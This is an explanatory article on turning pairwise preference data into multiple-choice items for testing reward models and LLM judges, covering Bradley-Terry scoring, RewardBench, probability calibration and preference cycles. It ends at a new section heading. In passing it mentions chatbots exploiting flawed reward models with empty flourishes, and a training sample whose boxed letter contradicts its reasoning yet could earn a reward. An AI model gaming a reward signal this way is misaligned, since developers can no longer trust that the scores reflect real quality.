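# Turning pairwise human preference data into multiple-choice items for evaluating reward models and judges

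## Preference pairs, reward models, judges and multiple-choice items

Developers of chatbots and other language models collect large numbers of human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. They use these judgements to train programs that score responses automatically. A common way to check whether the scores agree with people's preferences is a multiple-choice test. Each question consists of a prompt and two or more candidate responses, one of them marked as the best, and the program answers correctly if it ranks that response first. Most human judgements compare only two responses, so questions with more options usually have to be assembled from several comparisons, and how developers combine them affects what the test score means.

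### Preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred (the chosen response) and the other not (the rejected response). *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert's lecture for a course on training language models, gives a toy example about the capital of France. One response is just "Paris." and the other is "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower." The annotator, who labels the pair, prefers the second. Both are correct, so the label reflects a preference for the fuller answer, and another annotator might well have preferred the one-word reply.

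Both answers in a pair can also be wrong. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, print a pair in which the user asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph about the Amazon. The chosen response gives two for "Amazon" and the rejected response gives one, but the word appears seven times. "Chosen" means better than the alternative shown, a point that Lambert calls subtle but important in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It does not mean correct, or better than a third response that the annotator never saw.

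Researchers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a response, and, as Lambert points out, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparing is also easier than grading. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, it found comparisons almost as useful as numbers.

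The simplest way to collect preference pairs is to show people two responses side by side. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one to continue with. They recorded their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to better or worse for training. More recent collections are more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 samples, each judged by three to five annotators. The annotators chose among six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or declared neither response valid. For each sample, the researchers kept the three judgements that were closest together, discarded the sample if even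 those were far apart, and otherwise averaged them. Each preference in the dataset therefore summarises several people's opinions, and the most contested cases have been removed.

Annotators can also compare more than two responses at once. Ziegler and colleagues had them pick the best of four, because they then have to read and understand the prompt only once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of k responses without ties contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Both kinds of data already contain a human answer to a question with more than two options.

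Some preference pairs are not based on human preferences. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", a short program can check which response complies. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the ratings come from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and developers pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. All of these pairs are stored in the same format, as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A model that reproduces the labels agrees with people on the mathematics pairs only if people prefer correct answers, and on the UltraFeedback pairs only to the extent that GPT-4's ratings match people's preferences.

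### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers usually build it by changing the last layer of a language model so that it outputs a number instead of text. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a training program adjusts a chatbot so that its responses earn higher scores. Errors in the reward model can pass into the chatbot, which is a good reason to test the reward model first.

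Preference pairs contain choices and no numbers, so something has to link the two. Usually this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

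Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. A developer can't interpret a score of 2 by itself, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Scores of 12 and 11, for example, also give 0.73.

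Training runs the formula backwards. For each pair the training program computes a penalty,

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right),$$

and adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty small. If the chosen response is ahead by 1, the penalty is about 0.31; if it is behind by 1, the penalty is about 1.31.

This formula fits its current use in reward modelling less closely than it appears to. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the responses of two language models. The "players" on Chatbot Arena are the models, and in the data the paper cites, 130 models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. In reward modelling the players are individual responses, and each is typically compared with only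 one other response, once. That is far too few matches to estimate a response's score from its own record, so the reward model has to infer the score from features that the response shares with other texts in the training data.

Sun and colleagues also argue that exact probabilities matter little if the goal is to find good responses. A reward model only needs to rank the responses correctly, even if its score differences are too large or too small. Multiple-choice scoring usually doesn't depend on the size of these differences either, so a model that puts the right response ahead by 0.01 earns the same credit as one that puts it ahead by 10.

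### Judges

A judge is a language model prompted to rate one or more responses or pick the best. It is often a chatbot with no special training for the task. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes three ways to use a judge: grading a single response, say from 1 to 10, choosing between two responses, or ranking a list.

For multiple-choice testing, the most important difference between a judge and a reward model is the input each receives. An ordinary reward model scores each response alone, so a response's score doesn't depend on its position or on the other options. Shuffling the options therefore cannot change the result, and adding a response C cannot reverse the order of A and B.

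A judge usually receives all the options together in one prompt, so its answer may change when A and B swap places (position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears) or when a weak third response is added. But a judge can also check the responses against each other, for example when two give different dates for the same event. A reward model can't do this because it scores each response separately.

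Whether a model is called a reward model or a judge does not always indicate how it evaluates responses. A judge that grades each response separately works like a reward model in this respect, though two responses can easily tie when only ten grades are available. *RightDiff* (2026) also lists an intermediate family, generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a preference. Before interpreting a score, it therefore helps to know whether the model was given the options together or one at a time.

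### Items, accuracy and chance

An item is a multiple-choice question made up of a prompt and two or more candidate responses. The response that counts as correct is the key, and the others are distractors. A preference pair is already a two-option item, with the chosen response as the key and the rejected response as the distractor.

Pair accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. For items with k options, k-option accuracy is the share of items in which the model ranks the key above all the distractors. The chance level is the expected score from random guessing. With one key among k options, it is 1/k, or 50% for two options and 25% for four. So a score of 55% is close to chance on pairs but more than twice the chance level on four-option items.

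Suppose a reward model scores the key 1.2 and the three distractors 1.5, 0.4 and −0.3. The model fails the four-option item because one distractor scores higher than the key. If the same item is split into three pairs, each with the key and one distractor, the model gets two right and one wrong.

Papers often call k-option accuracy "best-of-N accuracy", but "best-of-N" also names a sampling procedure in which a chatbot generates N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses both meanings, with "best-of-4" as the test format and best-of-N sampling as one of the uses that the test should predict. Someone selects the test responses in advance and marks one as right, whereas sampling uses whatever the chatbot produces, with no marked answer and possibly several good responses or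 none. A reward model that does well on the test may also do well in sampling, but showing this takes evidence.

### RewardBench and the pairwise test

The standard form of the pairwise test comes from RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2024 as the first general benchmark for reward models. Each entry is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores each response separately, and the entry counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. RewardBench reports the percentage of wins, which would be 50% by chance. The entries fall into five sections, and the reason one response counts as better varies a good deal between sections.

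| Section | Pairs | Why the chosen response counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | It comes from a stronger model, or GPT-4 rated it higher; the researchers then checked the pairs by hand |
| Chat Hard | 456 | It follows the instruction better, often against a polished response to a slightly different request; a few pairs use close GPT-4 ratings |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a dangerous or offensive request, or answers a harmless one that only sounds dangerous |
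| Reasoning | 1,431 | Its code or mathematics is correct and the other response contains an error |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | It is the preferred response in one of four older preference datasets |

Only the last section, Prior Sets, consists mainly of human preferences of the kind crowdworkers give. It is by far the largest section, but Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of each other section, partly because the data were noisy and the tasks poorly defined. It therefore makes up one ninth of the overall score. The best open model in their 2024 results got 97.3% on Reasoning and 74.3% on Prior Sets, and none of the top twenty got above 75.3% on Prior Sets. Part of the gap may be due to people disagreeing about such pairs.

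RewardBench now does little to separate good reward models from each other. By May 2025 the top models scored above 95%, and Wang and colleagues judged it no longer relevant for evaluating the strongest ones. Even a perfect overall score would mostly show that a model can spot bugs, wrong answers and misplaced refusals. That ability is relevant to human preferences, since people generally want correct code, but it differs from predicting which of two decent poems they will like.

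Moving from two options to several adds a further problem. Suppose one annotator preferred response A to B, another preferred C to D, and all four responses answer the same prompt. The four can easily be combined into one item, but nobody has compared A with C, so the data don't show which response people would prefer overall. Whoever builds the item has to get the answer key from an assumption such as the Bradley-Terry model, from a correctness check, or by going back and asking people.

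## Asking a model to choose between the two responses of one pair

With only two options, no comparisons are missing, and turning a preference pair into a multiple-choice item is mostly formatting. Some formatting decisions still change what the item measures.

### The two-option template

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic paper on training a chatbot with feedback from another model, used a simple layout. The conversation comes first, then an instruction that defines "better", then the two responses under the letters (A) and (B), and finally the words "The answer is:", which the model has to complete. The pair about the capital of France would look like this:

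> A user asked for the capital of France.
> Which response is more helpful?
> (A) Paris.
> (B) Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower.
> The answer is:

The annotator preferred the fuller answer, so the key is B. Whoever builds the test should randomize the order of the two responses for each pair. If the preferred response always went second, a model could score 100% by answering B every time.

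Bai and colleagues wrote 16 versions of the instruction, which they called principles, and drew one at random for each pair. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Another is to choose the less harmful response while avoiding preachy ones. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same layout, with four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power. In both projects, the researchers used the template to label pairs that had no human label, taking the model's answer as the label. Testing a model with the same template requires pairs that are already labeled.

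An existing label is a fair answer key only if the instruction given to the model matches the one given to the annotators. In earlier work, Anthropic asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless response, which probably produced many labels in favour of evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For its 2022 comparisons, it told workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engages with the request and explains its objections. The same pair could therefore get opposite labels under the two instructions, and a model given the new instruction but scored against the old labels could be marked wrong for following it.

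### Three ways to read the answer

The simplest method is to take the letter the model writes as its answer. This works with any model, even one that returns only text, and is how most people would expect a multiple-choice test to work.

A second method uses the probabilities behind the letter. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The answer is:", the tester reads off the probabilities of the two letters and rescales them to add up to 1:

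$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the normalised probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

On a single question, the two methods agree as long as the model writes its most probable letter. They can differ when the tester combines several answers. Because of position bias, testers often ask each question twice, swapping the responses the second time. Suppose the chosen response gets a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Counting letters gives each response one vote, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities gives the chosen response 0.6, so it wins. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on RewardBench, counting a tie as half a point. Without written reasoning, averaging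 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 58.9% to 68.6%. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o only from 89.7% to 90.5%, because GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers less often.

The third method does without letters. The tester shows the model the prompt and computes how probable the model finds each response as a continuation. Raw probabilities favour short responses, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. One remedy is to average over tokens. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a different one, the mutual information between a query q and a response a:

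$$I(a, q) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the response after the query, and the denominator is its probability without the query. The score measures how much more likely the query makes the response. Suppose "Paris." has a log probability of −3 after the question and −9 without it, while a longer answer has −30 and −42. The short answer has a much higher raw probability, but the long one has the higher mutual information, 12 compared with 6. Length lowers both the numerator and the denominator, so much of its effect cancels. Askell and colleagues reported that the choice of measure made a significant difference to their results because their responses varied greatly in length.

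This third method, the letter question, tests whether a model can identify the preferred response when given both, whereas the probability of a response reflects what the model would tend to write. A model may well identify a good answer that it would rarely produce.

### The 438 Anthropic comparisons

Researchers have given preference pairs to language models in this way since at least 2021. Askell and colleagues wrote 221 comparisons, with about fifty each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and the rest in a mixed category. They tested models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and used mutual information to determine which response each model chose. Larger models did better, as did models that first received a 4,600-word text containing 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

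The researchers acknowledged that they had not tried to separate good values from general ability, so a larger model could improve simply by knowing more. They also found it ironic that the models did best on honesty, since the same models made things up in conversation. The models were better at recognising an honest response than at writing one. The answer keys were the researchers' own rankings, so a high score meant agreement with the preferences of the people who wrote the questions, not those of a broad group of users.

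By 2022 models were getting well over 90% of the 221 comparisons right, and Bai and colleagues added 217 harder ones. Most of these tested subtle points of harmlessness, and some had an evasive response as the distractor. The researchers used all 438 to test preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models, which it had trained on several hundred thousand human labels. These scored each response separately. The researchers also gave the pairs as two-option questions to ordinary language models and to a chatbot trained only to be helpful.

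The larger language models were significantly more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Bai and colleagues gained a little more accuracy by sampling five chains of reasoning per question and averaging the letter probabilities that followed each. If the five probabilities for A were 0.99, 0.98, 0.02, 0.97 and 0.99, the average would be 0.79. With these methods the language models came close to the preference models, and the trend suggested that language models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with them. The small gain from averaging calls for some caution, because one percentage point on 438 questions is only four or five questions.

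The result was important at the time because it suggested that a model could judge harmlessness without training on human labels for it. It is weaker evidence on whether scoring or choosing is the better test format, because the two kinds of model differed in their training as well as in how they answered.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs in two ways, by grading each response from 0 to 100 and by choosing between them. The separate grades were equal in 59.8% of pairs, since the model used only about 20 different values, while choosing directly produced ties in 3.9%. With ties counted as half right, agreement with stored quality scores for the responses was 60.5% for grading and 80.6% for choosing. Landesberg did not trace those stored scores back to human votes, so the results show that choosing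 recovers distinctions that coarse grades hide, but not how often people would agree with the model.

Weaker models may do worse when choosing between two responses than when grading each one separately. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without written reasoning, scored 90.5% on RewardBench when choosing and 88.0% when grading separately. But Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, got at best 75.4% when choosing and 81.6% when grading separately on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human judgements. Written reasoning also had mixed effects. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. The advantage that Bai and colleagues saw in 2022 therefore doesn't always hold.

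### Are the letter probabilities trustworthy?

Accuracy doesn't reflect how large the probabilities are, but their size matters if someone uses them as a measure of confidence or as training labels. They then need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which the model gives a 70% probability should be right.

Bai and colleagues found the letter probabilities on their new questions reasonably well calibrated when the model answered without reasoning. They relied on this in the next stage of their project, in which a language model answered 182,831 two-option questions about harmlessness and its answers served to train a preference model. Instead of recording only the winning letter, they used the normalised probability as the target. With a target of p for response A, the training penalty is smallest when the score difference is

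$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A target of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4, and a target of 0.99 to one of about 4.6. These graded labels led to much better results than labels of 0 and 1.

Reasoning before answering made the model's probabilities poorly calibrated. The model usually named the better option at the end of its reasoning, so the probability of the letter that followed was close to 0 or 1. A chatbot trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues first limited the probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8, which helped slightly, and then to between 0.4 and 0.6, which helped more. The tighter limit turns both 0.61 and 0.99 into 0.60, so the label still shows which response won but almost nothing about how clearly. Averaging over several pieces of reasoning would have restored some of that information, but it would have required generating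 more text.

Wang and colleagues later measured the same effect. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's letter probabilities on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 0.065, where an even split between the letters gives 0.5. With reasoning, the average fell to 0.002.

More recent studies are less favourable, even to answers without reasoning. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on pairs from three benchmarks. On MT-Bench it chose the right letter 73.1% of the time, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.239. If the whole gap was overconfidence, the model was about 97% sure on average. The calibration errors on RewardBench and Chatbot Arena were 0.210 and 0.218. In most tests, averaging the probabilities from both orders of the responses reduced this error, because the average is nearer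 to 50% when the model's answer changes with the order.

Landesberg compared letter probabilities with answers to the question "What is the probability that A is better than B?" on 490 pairs. The table groups the answers by the probability given to A.

| Probability given to A | Letter probability: average | A was better | Probability in words: average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
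| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

Most of the letter probabilities fell into the top and bottom rows. When the letter probability for A was close to 1, A was better in only 61% of cases. The probabilities stated in words had a smaller average error, 0.12 against 0.27. But Badshah and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about switching to them. In their tests, confidence stated in words also had a smaller calibration error than letter probabilities, but for the small Qwen model it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states 75% and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

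The 2022 and later findings may differ because the studies used different kinds of models. For labels produced without reasoning, Bai and colleagues used a language model that had no chat training, while Badshah and colleagues tested chat models. Neither study isolates this factor, so this explanation is a guess.

There is no simple correction either. A common approach flattens all the probabilities by the same rule, for example turning 0.98 into 0.875 and 0.02 into 0.125. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) found this insufficient for judges that compare pairs. The rule never changes which answers have the highest confidence, so a mistake made with high confidence still ranks above a correct answer given with low confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead proposes linear probes, small classifiers that estimate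 confidence from a model's internal activity. It also distinguishes calibration for questions of correctness, where low confidence should flag a likely error, from calibration for questions of preference, where a probability of 60% may be exactly right because people's tastes differ.

### Training a chatbot on two-option questions

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu (2025) used the same conversion to train a chatbot's writing. Reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check each answer and reward the correct ones. No such check exists for a poem, so they turned preference pairs into multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the letter the model chooses.

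Zhang and colleagues took about 20,000 pairs from three existing preference datasets and put each into a template that asks the model, as an "expert evaluator", which of two responses is better. The model reasons in writing and then puts A or B in a box. A program gives a reward of 1 if the letter matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. They removed questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time but set no lower limit, so they kept questions that the model always got wrong, some of which may have the wrong label.

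Training only on such questions improved the model's reasoning but made its responses very short, which is unsurprising when the required answer is a letter. To keep the responses from shortening, the researchers added some ordinary training in which the model wrote full responses and a reward model scored them. This added training used a 5% sample of the prompts from a second dataset and counted for a tenth as much in the training objective as the questions did.

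The comparison runs used a reward model throughout, with the same number of samples and computing budget. On seven benchmarks for chat, creative writing and following instructions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, averaged 40.76 points with the new method and 37.47 with the reward model alone. The paper highlights this 3.29-point gain. Before this training, the model scored 32.66.

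The 3.29-point average gain comes from comparing two runs that used mostly different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues drew both runs' prompts from the same set, the gain was 1.75 points. The average also combines benchmarks with very different scales, and nearly three quarters of the 3.29 points come from two of them, AlpacaEval 2.0 and a creative writing test. A smaller reasoning model gained 2.30 points. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has no built-in reasoning, gained 0.50 and did worse than the comparison run on three of the seven benchmarks. Scores for open-ended writing on such benchmarks come largely from AI judges, so the results don't directly show that people would like the new responses better.

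The researchers also checked whether the model had improved simply because it saw more preference data. They trained it on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one without giving the model a question to answer. It scored only 33.77. Training on the pairs alone was not enough, though this run also lacked the reward model and did not train the model on its own responses.

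Checking the chatbot's letter against the stored label takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The chatbot can't learn to exploit this check with empty flourishes, as it can with a flawed reward model. But the check verifies only that the letter matches the label, which still records a person's choice or, in some datasets, another model's. If annotators favoured long answers, the check will reward a preference for length just as reliably.

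Guessing also earns the reward half the time, whatever the model wrote beforehand. Zhang and colleagues show a sample in which the model compares two recipes for herbal tea, concludes that the first is better, and then gives B as its boxed answer. The sample's template contributed to the mismatch by asking for a number in one place and a letter in another. If B was the correct answer, the program would have rewarded an argument for the wrong recipe.

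*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), which covers systems that handle images as well as text, gives a model +1 for choosing the response the human label favors and −1 otherwise. It presents each pair in both orders and adds a further point only if both answers are right. A model that always picks the first response never earns this bonus, and one that guesses at random earns it a quarter of the time. The method rewards the model separately for writing responses, so it does not rely on practice at choosing to improve the writing.

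*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses the human label to check written grading criteria. A model drafts five sets of criteria for each pair, and a second step tests whether a judge following them would pick the response that people chose. The method revises or discards criteria that fail. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the pairs have no human label. The chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, the training program pairs them at random, and a judge compares each pair in both orders. The winners receive a reward, and ties are left out of training. The format is the same as in a two-option test, but the judge's choice replaces the answer key, and that step doesn't check the choice against human preferences.

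## Building items with three or more options from pairs and rankings

An item with three or more options has a key only if people prefer one response to every distractor and all the responses answer the same prompt. Pairs from different prompts therefore can't be merged. For example, if one pair answers a request for a retirement toast and another answers a request for a soup recipe, no annotator has compared a toast with a recipe, and an item combining all four responses would mostly test whether a model can identify which ones are on topic.

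Two pairs with the same prompt, A over B and C over D, are not enough to build a four-option item, because the correct answer could be A or C. If people also prefer A to C, then A has beaten B and C directly, but its win over D is inferred from A beating C and C beating D. This inference assumes that preferences are transitive, which they often are but need not be.

The safest evidence for an item with k options is therefore k − 1 direct comparisons, one between the key and each distractor. Comparisons among the distractors are unnecessary. Fewer than k − 1 comparisons are never enough, because each distractor must lose at least one. A chain (A over B, B over C, C over D) also uses three comparisons for four options, but only one of them includes A, so A's wins over C and D must be inferred by assuming transitivity.

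### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a short toast for a colleague's retirement, and a chatbot writes four. A is warm, B is funny, C is formal and D is generic. People compare every pair, and the table shows the winners in two imagined cases.

| Comparison | Winner, case 1 | Winner, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A |
| A or C | A | **C** |
| A or D | A | A |
| B or C | B | B |
| B or D | B | B |
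| C or D | C | C |

In case 1, A wins all three of its comparisons, so it is the key. The other toasts can also be ranked consistently, but the item doesn't need this. A would still be the key if B had beaten C, C had beaten D, and D had beaten B.

Case 2 differs in a single judgement, which creates a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every toast has lost at least once, so there is no key. Counting wins doesn't help, because A, B and C have two each, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these six results would give all three the same score.

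If nobody had compared A with C, the two cases would look identical, because the other five judgements are the same in both. Transitivity would then make A the key in both cases, which would be right only in case 1.

Leaving out a response can turn case 2 into a valid three-option item. Without C, toast A beats B and D, so A is the key. Leaving out A instead makes B the key, and leaving out B makes C the key. Whoever chooses which response to drop therefore also chooses the key, even though the judgements stay the same. The alternatives are to discard the set or to ask more people.

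One option can also beat all the others by luck. Suppose the four toasts are equally good and each of the six judgements is a coin toss. The probability that one toast wins all three of its comparisons is 4 × 1/8, or 50%. The set would then get a key, but a second round of judgements might well produce a different one. Collecting several judgements of each pair gives some protection against this.

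### Why majorities can go in circles

A cycle looks like evidence that somebody made a mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that it need not be. Suppose three people rank the first three toasts:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Each person's preferences are consistent. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but the majorities form a cycle. Asking more people with the same mix of tastes wouldn't remove it. These toasts therefore have no key under majority rule. If we inferred from the first two majorities (A over B, B over C) that A is the key, we would be choosing a response that two of the three people like less than C.

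How the judgements are collected affects how often cycles occur. If three people rank three responses at random and all three vote on every pair, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. If a different person judges each pair, the results are like three independent coin tosses, and 2 of the 8 possible outcomes are cycles, or 25%. Real annotators share many tastes, so both figures should be lower in practice. Still, collecting one judgement per pair from many different people can produce a lot of cycles even if nobody is careless.

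### MR2Bench-Video: a ranking from 94,000 judgements

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to build items with three or more options from pairwise human preferences. Its benchmark, MR2Bench-Video, has 497 questions about 489 videos, with answers from up to 19 models. Crowdworkers saw a video, a question and two answers side by side, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. In total, 1,116 people made about 94,000 judgements.

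*Molmo2* (2026), which introduces a family of open models for images and video, describes a human-preference study that ranks models by Elo score, a rating system known from chess. Each pair of models was compared about 551 times, which is plenty for ranking models. But a multiple-choice item needs a ranking of the answers to a single question, and 551 comparisons spread over 497 questions give only about 1.1 judgements for each pair of answers.

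*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video, used a smaller but denser set of comparisons. Seven annotators compared the outputs of six models on 50 prompts, covering all 15 pairs for every prompt. They cast 2,696 votes on the 750 pairs, about 3.6 per pair. The purpose was again to rank models, but one could use such data to check directly, for each prompt, whether one video beats the other five.

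Yang and colleagues had to deal with many cycles. They first combined the judgements into a graph of 57,998 arrows (edges), each running from a preferred answer to the other answer in the pair. The 19 answers to each question form 171 pairs, or about 85,000 across 497 questions, so at most 68% of the pairs had a recorded winner. Ties, opposing votes and pairs that nobody compared probably account for the rest.

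They then removed edges until the graph had no cycles, which left 45,036 edges. They sorted the answers to each question so that every remaining edge ran from a higher-ranked answer to a lower-ranked one, and sampled four answers from each ranking. After filtering, 495 four-option items remained, each with its highest-ranked answer as the key.

The removal step follows the method in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each edge is weighted by the votes for one answer minus the votes for the other. The aim is to break every cycle by removing the set of edges with the smallest total weight. Finding that set takes too long for large graphs, so Hu and colleagues use a fast approximation.

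Suppose A beats B by three votes, B beats C by two and C beats A by one. Removing the edge with the smallest margin, from C to A, leaves A on top, which is sensible because that result was the closest. But if each result rests on one vote, the margins are equal, and each of the three possible removals leaves a different winner. With about 1.1 judgements per pair, most edges in MR2Bench-Video must be close to this second case. Comparisons with other answers can help to decide which edge to remove. If A also beats most of the remaining answers and C loses to them, a single vote for C over A looks anomalous. Where these comparisons don't help, the outcome depends on the details of the algorithm.

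### What did the discarded edges mean?

The removal step discarded 12,962 edges, or 22% of the human results in the graph. Yang and colleagues attribute the cycles to disagreement between annotators, but give no breakdown. Some of the discarded results were probably mistakes, such as when a crowdworker missed a detail in the video. Others may have been nearly arbitrary choices between two equally good answers, or considered opinions from people who wanted something else from an answer, as in Condorcet's example. One judgement per pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Deleting mistakes makes the answer key more accurate, but deleting considered opinions makes people look more unanimous than they were.

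Hu and colleagues developed the method for language models acting as judges, whose choices can also form cycles. They assume that there is one true order and that each judgement is a noisy copy of it. Under this assumption they prove that the method recovers the true order if there are enough judgements. In the simplest case, where the true order ranks all m pairs of responses and each judgement is right with probability 0.5 + ε, the guarantee from N complete sets of judgements is

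$$P(\text{true order recovered}) \ge 1 - 2m\,e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For 19 answers, m is 171. If each judgement is right 80% of the time, ε is 0.3, and N has to reach 130 before the right-hand side rises above zero. MR2Bench-Video has only about one judgement per pair. The method may work much better than this worst-case bound suggests, and finding the best of four answers is easier than recovering a full order of 19. But the proof does not support the method with this little data, and it assumes one true order, which is in doubt when people have different tastes.

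The sorting step also adds some arbitrariness. If A and B both beat C but neither has been ranked above the other, then A, B, C and B, A, C are equally valid orders, and an item containing all three could have either A or B as its key. Hu and colleagues rank each response by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain, and break the remaining ties in lexicographic order, so a response's label can decide whether it ranks first. After the removals, only about 53% of answer pairs in MR2Bench-Video were still ordered by a direct human judgement. The order of the other pairs comes from chains of judgements or from the sorting procedure.

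OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the key in 87.1% of the items in the companion image benchmark but in only 50.1% of the video items. Yang and colleagues conclude that judging answers about video remains hard for models. That may well be true, but many wrong or arbitrary keys would also lower the scores.

### MR2Bench-Image: items drawn from full rankings

For the image benchmark, Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by getting full rankings from the start. They took 240 prompts with images, based on real conversations with a chatbot, and collected answers from eight models. Annotators ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The researchers then drew four of the eight at random and kept their relative order, so the highest-ranked of the four is the key.

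A single ranking can't contain a cycle, and it places the key above every distractor without any inference from other people's choices. But ranking is more work for the annotator, who has to keep eight answers in mind. It also hides inconsistency, because someone who ranks A above C might have preferred C in a direct comparison. The absence of cycles is therefore partly a product of the format.

The random draw also leaves out the best of the eight answers half the time. In 20 of the 70 possible sets of four, the key is the answer that people ranked second, and in 15 it is one they ranked third, fourth or fifth. Difficulty varies too, since the draw may put the first-ranked answer against the sixth, seventh and eighth, or against the second, third and fourth.

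### When a language model supplies the preferences

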